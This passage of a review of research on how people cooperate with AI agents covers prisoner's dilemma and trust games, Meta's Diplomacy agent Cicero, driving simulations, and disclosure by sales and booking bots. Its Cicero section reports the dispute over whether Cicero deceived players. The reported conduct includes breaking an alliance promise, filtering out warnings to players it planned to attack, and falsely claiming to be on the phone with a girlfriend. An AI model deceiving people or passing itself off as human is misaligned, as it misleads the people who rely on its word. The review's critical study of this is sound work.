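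new level = λᵐ × old level + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff in those m rounds

λ is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher λ means slower learning. If λᵐ is 0.9, the old level is 3, and S++ has earned 1 point a round, then the new level is 2.8.

The punishment lasts just long enough to leave the partner with fewer points than keeping the deal would have earned. Suppose the partner defects once while S++ cooperates, and so earns 5 points instead of 3. S++ then defects, which limits the partner to 1 point a round. After one round of punishment the partner has 6 points, the same as from two rounds of cooperation. After two it has 7, compared with 9 from three rounds of cooperation, so S++ ends the punishment and offers the deal again. If the partner cooperates during the punishment, it earns nothing in that round, so one round is enough.

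S++ isn't simply generous, however. One of its strategies quickly learns to defect every time against a partner who always cooperates.

S++ was less successful with people than with copies of itself. In four games, it and its human partner both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, though pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently. Crandall and colleagues then let the players send each other messages from a fixed list, including proposals, threats and praise. In a study with 66 people, who did not know whether their partner was human, the messages doubled mutual cooperation both between people and between people and the algorithm.

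### True and false labels

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, used S++ without messages to test how people act when they think their partner is a bot. They recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk. Each person played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and 350 people played with another person while 348 played with S++. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and lied to the rest, so 160 people believed S++ was a person and 180 believed a person was a bot.

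People who played with the bot S++ cooperated in 46% of rounds, compared with 41% for those who played with a person. Cooperation between people declined as the game went on but stayed steady with S++. When people knew that S++ was a bot, however, they cooperated about ten percentage points less than when they thought it was a person, which eliminated its advantage. They also cooperated less with a human partner when they believed that partner was a bot.

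The label made no significant difference in the first round but did in the second and third, even after the researchers controlled for the partner's earlier behaviour. That behaviour mattered more than the label, with about twice the effect in the second round. The first-round estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the label as large as the one in the third round.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe a prejudice that people did not overcome, although the bot was cooperative. S++'s learning may have made the loss of cooperation larger. Its aspiration level started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and fell further with people who knew they were playing with a bot. As the level falls, S++ becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. People who were slightly wary at the start may therefore have ended up with a less cooperative partner.

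Before the game, the researchers told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that the data suggested people did better if they treated it like a human. These participants behaved essentially the same as those who had received no advice. But participants who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more, so the prejudice probably cost people money.

### Expecting cooperation and not returning it

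In a repeated game, a player might defect out of distrust, out of greed or in retaliation for an earlier round. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) ruled out retaliation by having people play only once. Its nine experiments, with almost 2,000 people, tested two explanations for why people cooperate less with machines. People might defect to protect themselves because they expect a machine to be selfish, or to take advantage of it because they expect it to cooperate.

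In the Trust game, the clearest test, the first player could either end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 points for herself with nothing for the first player. Each point was worth two cents. The researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to reason similarly to humans, and it cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

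| Game | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant, so distrust doesn't explain the results. A wish to outscore the AI doesn't explain them either. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperating partner gets 50 points instead of 100 but leaves the partner with nothing. People had little interest in giving up 50 points to outscore their partner, and cooperated with the AI almost as often as with a human.

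For their last experiment, Karpus and colleagues designed a game in which the second player could take a risk purely to be kind. The first player then chose either to take $2 and leave the other with nothing or to take $1 each. Of the first players with a human partner, 43% shared the money, compared with 22% of those with an AI partner. Those who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI.

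The evidence is weaker for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. The researchers used one-sided tests for these games, which look for a difference in only one direction, and both results would have narrowly missed statistical significance with two-sided tests. Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust game and Chicken with 636 people and different descriptions of the AI. Participants again exploited the AI in the Trust game. In Chicken they cooperated more than before, partly because they exploited the AI less and partly, the researchers think, because people had become more cautious and cooperative during the pandemic.

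Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may not see a machine's cooperation as a sacrifice they should return. A person who cooperates has weighed her own interests against her partner's, whereas a machine does what it was programmed or trained to do and can't give its partner an angry look.

### The United States and Japan

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with the 604 Americans from the earlier experiments. The participants in Japan played the Trust game or the prisoner's dilemma with translated instructions and similar stakes. The researchers had predicted that Japanese participants would also exploit the AI, though possibly less.

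| Cooperated with | Human, US | AI, US | Human, Japan | AI, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

In Japan, neither difference between human and AI partners was significant. In the American Trust game, the odds that the second player cooperated with the AI were 0.17 times the odds with a human. The Japanese figure was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 1.28, which includes both no exploitation and a good deal of it. The researchers calculated that they had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw in Japan, if it was real. The Trust game gives good support for the finding that Japanese participants exploited the AI less than Americans did, but it is much less certain that they did not exploit it at all. In the prisoner's dilemma, even the difference between the countries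 was not significant among people who expected their partner to cooperate.

LMU's *Philosophy* (2025), a press release from the Munich university where Karpus works, attributes the difference to guilt. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans rated their guilt at 1.5 on average after exploiting a human and 0.7 after exploiting an AI. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI and about the same after exploiting a human. But these averages cover only people who exploited a cooperative partner, not those whom guilt stopped from doing so, so they can't show how much guilt restrains people. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that they have found only a correlation.

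The researchers collected the Japanese data in the summer of 2021, and the American data are older. Both datasets predate ChatGPT, so both groups may see AI differently now.

### What people expect from language models

Many people can now draw on their own experience of language models when they play with one. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with partners described as a human, a rule-based AI or a language model. Their comments suggest that they treated these partners differently because they expected different things from each.

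*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) examines what people expect of LLM opponents in a guessing contest. Three players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. A player who expects the others to average 50 should guess well below 50, but if the others reason the same way, everyone should guess lower still, and this reasoning stops only at zero.

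The 72 students in the experiment guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Three chose zero against other students, and 11 did against the models. Of those 11, six explained that the models could work out the answer. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize, although the players would split it equally whenever they all chose the same number.

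The students overestimated the models the researchers used, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which are now long out of date. Both models chose 50, so any lower guess would have won, and the mistake did not hurt the students' chances of winning. Practice may also explain some of the difference, because everyone played against people first. The difference in average guesses was no longer significant without the session in which the human version of this contest came first.

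### Talking to the machine

A language model differs from S++ most in its ability to converse, which it can't use in a game with only two buttons. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, let people talk to GPT-5.2 during repeated prisoner's dilemmas and told them that it was an AI. Each of the 234 participants played seven games, and after every round there was an 80% chance of another. Both players earned 30 points if they cooperated and 17 if they defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other nothing.

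| Partner | Chat | Participant cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each game | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Another person | Before every round | About 77% | 69% |

One conversation before the game was enough to make cooperation the norm. Anwar and Georgalos think this is because GPT-5.2 was predictable. It nearly always cooperated in the first round, kept to the rule it had stated and rarely defected first, so there were few problems for further conversation to fix.

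Participants who could chat before every round also seemed to use different strategies with the two kinds of partner. The researchers estimate that 40% of those playing with a person used tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. Among those playing with GPT-5.2, nobody seemed to use tit-for-tat, and 40% seemed to cooperate whatever happened. These estimates are uncertain because tit-for-tat looks the same as always cooperating when the partner never defects.

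The results don't show that people prefer to cooperate with an AI. The eight-point difference in cooperation rates was on the edge of statistical significance and had faded by the last three games. Participants had 120 seconds to chat with GPT-5.2 before each round but 40 with a person, and the two groups came from different universities. No pairs of people played without chatting, so the experiment can't show whether people would cooperate less with a silent AI than with a silent person.

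Without chat, about 40% of participants seemed to defect all the time, although they would have earned more points by cooperating. GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat. Against that strategy, someone who always defects earns 37 points once and 17 in each later round, or about 105 in a game of average length, compared with 150 for someone who always cooperates. GPT-5.2 could be predictable without being easy to exploit because it could respond in the next round. A robotaxi that has braked for a driver will probably never meet that driver again, so it cannot respond in this way.

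In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), 1,152 participants had a new partner every round, so they could not retaliate against an earlier one. They exchanged messages with each partner before playing, and always knew whether it was a person or a machine. The machines were language-model agents with one of three personas: always cooperative, selfish or fair. Participants cooperated significantly less with the always-cooperative agents than with other people, and even less with the selfish ones. Their cooperation with the fair agents, which balanced both players' interests but slightly favoured their own, did not differ significantly from their cooperation with people.

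| Agent's persona | Human cooperation compared with human partners (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Fair | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Cooperative | −0.52 |
| Selfish | −0.97 |

The fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected. Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises, and suggest that imperfection makes an agent seem more like a social partner. But the personas also differed in what they wrote, and the researchers did not vary broken promises separately, so the study does not show that a company's agent should lie now and then. The result for the cooperative agents is more useful, since it suggests that an agent that always gives way gets less cooperation than one that looks after its own interests a little, even if both can talk.

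### When nobody can see who did what

In larger groups, people may not be able to treat the machine differently. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put participants in groups of three people and one simple program, labelled as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, everyone received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. A player therefore got back only 0.375 of each token she put in, although the group gained overall.

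Among the 236 people in the final sample, the label made no detectable difference to contributions. The researchers could rule out an effect larger than 5 tokens, though they had not planned that test in advance. Contributions depended instead on how much the group and the participant had each put in last time.

Mutzner and colleagues think the label had no effect because participants saw only the group's total and could not tell what the AI had done. Participants may also have been reluctant to take advantage of the AI because holding back tokens would have hurt the two other people in the group. On a road, someone who cuts in on a robotaxi also delays the people behind it, but may not think of them.

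### From cents to roads and markets

In the Trust game, the second player gained 60 cents by exploiting her partner. A driver who cuts in on a robotaxi gains a few seconds and risks a crash, so the percentages from these games can't predict how often people will do it. The games are better evidence about people's motives, though those may not carry over to driving either.

Karpus and colleagues illustrate the prisoner's dilemma with two cars meeting where a broken-down truck narrows the road. If both slow down, they can pass each other safely, but if only one does, the other gains time. The payoffs don't quite fit, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma does better by defecting when the partner defects, whereas a driver facing a car that won't slow down does better to slow down than to meet it in the gap. That makes the encounter a game of Chicken, for which the evidence of exploitation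 is weaker. The Trust game is a closer match for a driver who can already see the other car giving way.

Players in these games also expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human would, whereas many drivers expect self-driving cars to be more cautious than people. A driver who felt just as guilty about cutting in on a robotaxi as on a human driver might therefore still do it more often.

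In most of these games, nobody was worse off when the AI lost. In 2021, Karpus and colleagues did tell some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and those participants still exploited it in the Trust game. But the researchers cite other studies in which people shared more with a computer if its earnings went to a particular person. A driver may therefore hesitate more before cutting in on a robotaxi with a visible passenger than on an empty one. Likewise, someone bargaining with an AI agent may be less ruthless if it represents a neighbour selling a bicycle than if it represents a large company.

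Guilt matters less where people accept that everyone is trying to win. The Norwegian day traders would have had little reason to feel guilty about outwitting a human professional, so facing a bot instead removed little restraint. Players in these experiments had to keep dealing with the bot, but in ordinary commerce a customer can leave when a chatbot says it is a bot, and the company loses the sale. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues mention that disclosure might help when people have negative feedback to give, since they may find it easier to give it to a bot than to a person whose feelings they could hurt.

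In the LMU release, Karpus conjectures that if people in Japan treat robots with the same respect as humans, robotaxis might take off in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York. Two games, each played once for small sums, are weak evidence for this. Robotaxis were already carrying passengers in San Francisco when he said it, so American habits had not prevented their use.

### Consent to being deceived

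Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that only the people who deal with bots can decide whether bots should be allowed to pass as human to get more cooperation, because anyone else who decided for them would violate their autonomy and dignity. Some people might accept being deceived in return for better results. But a bot can't ask someone's permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree in advance on a general policy that allowed bots to deceive them in certain situations.

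The researchers compare this with orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so that the jury doesn't know who is playing. The jury makes better choices with less information. The researchers also recognise that the comparison is imperfect, because a screen makes hiring both fairer and more efficient, while hiding a bot may improve efficiency but disrespect the person being deceived. The jurors can also see the screen and know that it is hiding something.

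This last difference also makes the benefit of such a policy uncertain. In the experiment, S++ did best with people who believed the researchers' false statement that it was human. Under a publicly agreed policy, people would know that any partner who seemed human might be a bot, so the policy might not produce the ten-point gain that S++ got from the lie. In Normann and Sternberg's pricing experiment, uncertain participants tended to take failed cooperation as a sign of an algorithm. Karpus and colleagues warned in 2021 that such doubts could make people more exploitative toward each other too.

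The effect of telling people that their partner is a bot may also have changed since 2019. In a study by Anwar and Georgalos, people who could talk to GPT-5.2 and knew it was a bot cooperated with it at least as much as with another person. The study did not test whether they would have cooperated even more if they had thought it was human.

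## An AI that played Diplomacy among people

S++ adjusted to each partner as the game went on. Many other game-playing programs finish learning before they play with people. They play a huge number of games against copies of themselves and repeat whatever earned the most points. This method, called self-play, has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go. It is less reliable when a program has to cooperate with people, because the copies can settle on conventions that no person shares.

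### Conventions that only copies share

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by delivering onion soup. In one ring-shaped kitchen, the cooks can walk clockwise or anticlockwise, and either works if both go the same way. For each part of the job, the self-play agents usually expected only one direction. People had no such preference, so the agents kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way.

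Self-play does not correct this habit, because both cooks run the same program and so go the same way round. The agent never loses points by assuming its partner will do what it does.

Wrongly assuming that the other player will play optimally does little harm in a competitive game. A chess program that plans for its opponent's best move does better if the opponent plays a worse one. In a cooperative game, the same mistake hurts both players. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an agent expects 8 points because it assumes a perfect partner, but gets 1 when the partner chooses differently.

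They then had 60 people play in five kitchens, each with one of three kinds of agent. One kind had trained with copies of itself, another with a varied population of agents, and the third with a simple model that imitated recorded human players. The third kind scored significantly higher than the other two overall. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best in the remaining two.

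The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues think this is because real people adapted to the self-play agents, for example by learning to keep out of their way. The advantage itself might have arisen because the human model behaved more randomly than a trained agent, so its partner learned to cope with variety rather than with people. The researchers doubt this, because agents trained with a varied population had the same trouble with people.

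### Seven players and no binding agreements

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe on the eve of the First World War. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and anyone who controls 18 wins outright. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, who can promise each other anything. Then all players submit their orders at the same time. A unit usually needs support from another unit to dislodge a defender, and that support can come from another player, so it's hard to get far alone. No agreement is binding, and a player finds out whether an ally has kept a promise only when the orders are revealed.

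Self-play had already caused problems in a version of Diplomacy without conversation. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), an agent called DORA, which learned without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version but played poorly in the full game with anyone but itself. Starting from human play did not fully solve the problem, because further self-play could undo the benefit. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), agents did better against human-like opponents if the researchers stopped training early or froze the part of the network that proposes moves.

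### A penalty for unusual moves

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presented the method that Meta later used in its Diplomacy agent, Cicero. The method first trains a model on records of human games to predict what people do. A planner then searches for good moves but is penalized for departing from the model's predictions.

For each possible move a, let h(a) be the probability that a person would choose it, v(a) its expected value, and p(a) the probability that the agent chooses it. The agent picks the probabilities that maximise

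Σ p(a) v(a) − λ Σ p(a) ln(p(a) ÷ h(a))

The first sum is the expected value of the agent's play. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the agent plays exactly as people do, and grows as it shifts toward moves that people rarely make. λ sets the size of the penalty.

At the maximum, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one move to another. The marginal gain must therefore be the same for every move:

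v(a) − λ ln(p(a) ÷ h(a)) − λ = constant

Solving for p(a) gives the rule

p(a) ∝ h(a) × exp(v(a) ÷ λ)

The agent takes the probability that a human would make each move, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the move's value, and scales the results so they add up to 1. In this invented example, a player has three possible moves.

| Move | Human probability | Value | Agent's probability, λ = 10 | Agent's probability, λ = 0.5 |
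|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support an ally | 60% | 4 | 57% | 7% |
| Defend at home | 30% | 5 | 31% | 27% |
| Attack the ally | 10% | 6 | 12% | 66% |

With λ at 0.5, the three weights are in the proportions 0.6, 2.22 (0.3 × e²) and 5.46 (0.1 × e⁴). The attack's share is 5.46 out of 8.28, or 66%. With λ at 10, the exponents are only 0.1 and 0.2, so the human probabilities hardly change.

λ works like a price on unusual behaviour. People attack a sixth as often as they support, so the agent prefers the attack only if it is worth at least λ × ln 6, or about 1.8λ, more. That is 18 points when λ is 10, and 0.9 when λ is 0.5. The attack is worth 2 points more, so the agent imitates people in the first case and optimises in the second. It never makes a move to which the model gives no probability at all, however valuable the move is.

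Up to a point, the game-playing agents that Jacob and colleagues built became more human-like as they got stronger. In chess, a model that imitated players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves, and 54.3% when combined with a search that stayed close to the model. In chess and Go, some settings of the search won more than 90% of games against the imitation model alone while still predicting human moves better. A model that only imitates good players seems to miss some of their planning.

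*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) also applies the method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Carroll and colleagues mention self-play agents that had learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, a code no human partner would immediately understand.

### How Cicero planned and talked

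Meta's team described the full system, Cicero, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022). They used records of 125,261 online games, 40,408 of which included conversation. Cicero's model estimated how likely a human was to make each move, based on the conversation as well as the board. If England had just agreed to withdraw a fleet, the model gave withdrawal a higher probability, but the planner could still predict an attack if England stood to gain enough from one. Since the value of a move depends on what everyone else does, the planner applied the rule to all the players, recalculated the values and repeated the process. The team also used this planning during self-play to keep the training close to human play.

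A language model then wrote the messages. Before each one, the planner gave it an *intent*, made up of the move Cicero currently planned and a move for the other player. The planner chose the other player's move by picking the best one for Cicero among those the person seemed reasonably likely to make. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the intent or gave away too much.

Cicero used a smaller λ when choosing its own final move than when predicting people's moves. In effect, it predicted that people would play more conventionally than it played itself.

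### Forty games in an online league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league with five-minute negotiation turns. Bakhtin and colleagues report that its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%, so Cicero earned about 1.8 times that. It ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game, and came first in an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

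The website told its users that it took part in AI research and that some types of game included AI agents. It did not tell Cicero's opponents that an AI agent was in their game, and players couldn't see each other's usernames. Nobody wrote anything during a game suggesting they thought they were playing with an AI. In a chat after one game, a player suspected that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the other players didn't pursue this.

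Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they kept Cicero secret because they wanted to see whether it could pass as human, and because they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently, as people did with S++. In their earlier experiments without conversation, several players said they had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it, often without success. The team told all the players about Cicero after the experiment and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

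The time limit probably helped Cicero pass as human. Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that players overlooked this because they were in a hurry and because people make similar mistakes.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, later ran 24 games in which people knew that a bot was taking part. Cicero won 20 of them. The researchers asked players to guess who was human and gave the guesses an F-score from 0 to 1. This score combines the share of a player's "bot" guesses that were right with the share of the bots that the player found. The average score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end.

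Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know such agents exist. However, Cicero filled every seat that a person did not, so in a game with three people, four of each person's six opponents were Cicero. A player who called all six bots would score 0.8 for finding the bots. Players' scores rose during the game, which suggests that they learned something, but the final score doesn't show that they could reliably tell a person from Cicero.

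The 2024 study also casts doubt on how much Cicero's conversation contributed to its success. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the researchers let three of the seven players talk, and varied whether they sent messages in full English, messages about moves only, or random messages from old games. Compared with random messages, the better of the other two kinds gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, and the margin of error included zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8. Talk may matter more in games with people, but Cicero persuaded them less often than other people did. When it suggested a move that a person had not been planning, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when another person made the suggestion.

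### Whether Cicero deceived its partners

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes Mike Lewis, a member of the team, as saying that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind". The team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, also said that Cicero did not always do what it had discussed but did not intentionally lie. Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player who worked on the project, told Vice in *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero played better when it was honest, as the best human players do.

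Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read the published game records and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea and, once England believed this, told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it planned the invasion with Germany before it promised to help England. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth. This definition does not require the system to have beliefs or intentions.

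*We need to talk about Cicero*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, explains how both accounts could fit the same messages. Cicero recalculated its intent whenever it sent or received a message. According to the post, Cicero's first message only asked Germany which of them should advance. Cicero could then have planned to support England when it promised to, and dropped that plan a moment later. The post still calls this an absurd way to think about deception, which it says depends on whether the messages and moves together mislead another player.

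The two sides disagree more about what counts as honesty than about what Cicero did. Meta's team cared whether each message matched the plan when Cicero sent it, but England needed to know what France would do when orders were submitted. People expect a promise to hold until then, so a player who read Cicero's messages as if a person had sent them would rely on them too much.

Cicero also had little incentive to keep its promises. A promise affected its final choice of moves mainly because people who make promises usually keep them. Suppose people keep their word 99 times as often as they break it after a certain conversation. Cicero used a λ of 0.003 for its own moves, so breaking the promise had to be worth only about 0.014 (0.003 × ln 99) more than keeping it for Cicero to prefer it. If the values are shares of the final score, that is 1.4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge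 that Cicero did not consider how its messages would affect its relationships later in the game.

It also withheld information by design. One filter blocked messages that would make its planned move less valuable, such as a warning to the player it was about to attack. Goff said that Cicero usually answered direct questions honestly.

Park and colleagues also describe what happened after a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Its honesty training concerned moves on the board, but this was a false statement about who was playing. A model that imitates how people explain an absence will give a human excuse unless someone prevents it.

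*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) agrees with the critics and classifies Cicero as deceptive because of its effect on other players, though it accepts that Cicero's designers aimed for honesty.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to count broken promises by using software to compare what players said they would do with their actual orders. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, and people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. This is weak evidence that Cicero was more honest, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real and it could not detect a false offer of an alliance.

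The players thought the opposite, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. But they were poor judges and caught only five of the lies people told each other.

People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. The paper reports rates of 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to people, but it divides both by the total number of messages people sent. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of player gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, which is still a clear difference. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players believed Cicero would not hold a grudge. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports that people lied to Cicero more once they recognised it as an AI.

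### Driving agents that stay close to human data

By 2025, researchers were using the same kind of penalty to train simulated drivers. An agent whose only goal is to reach its destination without crashing may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, as long as its copies do the same. Designers can add rules against each odd behavior, but one self-play system, GIGAFLOW, needed nine separately tuned rewards to produce natural driving.

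*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded self-play agents for actions that were likely under a large model of human driving, and penalised them for departing from that model. The agents are meant to play the other road users when engineers test self-driving software. On a benchmark that compares simulated traffic with real recordings, they scored 0.741 for realism, against 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best model that only imitates people. They also ran about ten times as fast as the imitation models, which matters when a test needs thousands of simulated drivers.

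Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how little human data would be enough. They first trained a small model to imitate a few recordings from Waymo's public dataset. They then trained new agents through the equivalent of about 63 years of self-play, with a penalty for departing from that model. The agents gained a point for reaching their destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. This penalty for departing from the model is largest when an agent neglects something people often do, whereas Cicero's is largest when the agent does something people rarely do.

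To measure how well the agents fitted in with human traffic, Cornelisse and colleagues put one agent at a time into 10,000 recorded scenes that it had not seen in training, while everyone else followed their recorded paths. Because the recorded vehicles can't react and may run into the agent from behind, the table includes only collisions that the agent caused.

| Training | Recorded driving used | Collisions caused (% of scenes) | Left the road (% of scenes) |
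|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5 | 16.8 |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Half an hour of recordings cut collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little further difference. The remaining collisions were also milder, with the share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. But the agents left the road about twice as often as those trained by self-play alone.

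The agents also drove more like people. Plain self-play rewards haste, and its agents finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for those with the penalty. In the researchers' videos, the slower agents keep more distance, avoid cutting in and give way at intersections. Their realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more. The best imitation model scored 0.755 but caused more collisions.

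These agents are far from ready to drive on real roads. They had a collision in 0.7% of the nine-second scenes, which would be about one every 20 minutes if the scenes were typical of ordinary driving. In the 200 hardest scenes, the rate was between 2.1% and 2.8%, though some of those collisions may have been unavoidable.

How human the "human data" is also remains unclear. The small model learned only the path of the Waymo car that recorded each scene, because that path is usually the most accurate. Cornelisse and colleagues call this human driving, but Alhuraish and colleagues' study of cut-ins treated the Waymo car in the company's recordings as self-driving. The agents may therefore have learned some habits of Waymo's software. The fall in collisions is still meaningful because the agents had to deal with human drivers in the test, but it may not come from human conventions alone.

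Another weakness of the test is that an agent can do well by learning to avoid vehicles that never respond. Agents that trained directly against recorded traffic caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes, fewer than any in the table, but they did worse when they met copies of themselves. A recorded driver can't start going first after noticing that an agent tends to wait, whereas the New Yorkers who met the contingent car in virtual reality could at least react to it. Cornelisse and colleagues accept that it's an open question whether their results would carry over to real roads.

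## AI agents that sell, book and bargain, and the duty to say what they are

Mistaking an AI agent for a person can cost people money in commerce, whereas Cicero's opponents could lose only a board game. In May 2018, Google announced Duplex, a system that phoned businesses to book tables and appointments. Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, complained about the stilted voices of existing phone systems and wanted people to be able to talk to computers as naturally as they talk to each other. When Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demonstrated Duplex, it said "uh" and "mmhmm" as a person might. NDTV reported that he did not mention any plan to tell the people Duplex called that they were talking to a machine.

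An "uh" shows the listener that an answer is coming, but it also suggests that a person is thinking of one.

Critics said that robots should not try to trick people, and Google promised to build disclosure into Duplex. In the trials that followed, according to Scientific American, calls opened with lines such as "Hi, I'm the Google Assistant, calling to make a reservation for a client." Duplex then said that the call was automated and would be recorded. Nick Fox, a Google vice president, said in June 2018 that some businesses had hung up, and that the company still had to learn whether people were comfortable talking to Duplex or found it strange.

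### What disclosure cost a sales bot

A restaurant that hangs up on Duplex loses a booking it probably wanted, but people have less reason to stay on the line with a machine that is trying to sell them something. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The researchers told some customers about the chatbot at the start of the call, some later and some not at all.

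Customers who didn't know they were talking to a chatbot bought as often as those who spoke to proficient workers, and about four times as often as those who spoke to inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot cut its purchase rate by more than 79.7%, to roughly the same rate as inexperienced workers.

Customers judged the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic after it identified itself as an AI, though it was no less competent. Luo and colleagues found that disclosure had a smaller negative effect on people with experience of AI, and when it came late. But late disclosure serves customers poorly, because anyone who would have hung up on a machine has already listened to it by then.

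The calls were tightly scripted and took place years before most people had talked to a language model. If experience with these models weakens the effect, disclosure may cost a company much less in 2026, but the 2019 figures can't show how much less.

### Bargaining with someone marked as AI

A buyer who stays on the line may still offer an AI agent worse terms. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) studied 2,234 people in the United States who bargained in groups of three over 12 points. Any two players could close a deal without the third by agreeing on a split and holding to it for ten seconds. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and one round picked at random determined each player's bonus. The screen labeled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was a person, and none knew how they were labeled on the others' screens.

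The table covers groups in which players saw both labels.

| | Presented as human | Presented as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the final deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average payoff when included | £0.996 | £0.873 |
| Average payoff over all rounds | £0.879 | £0.725 |

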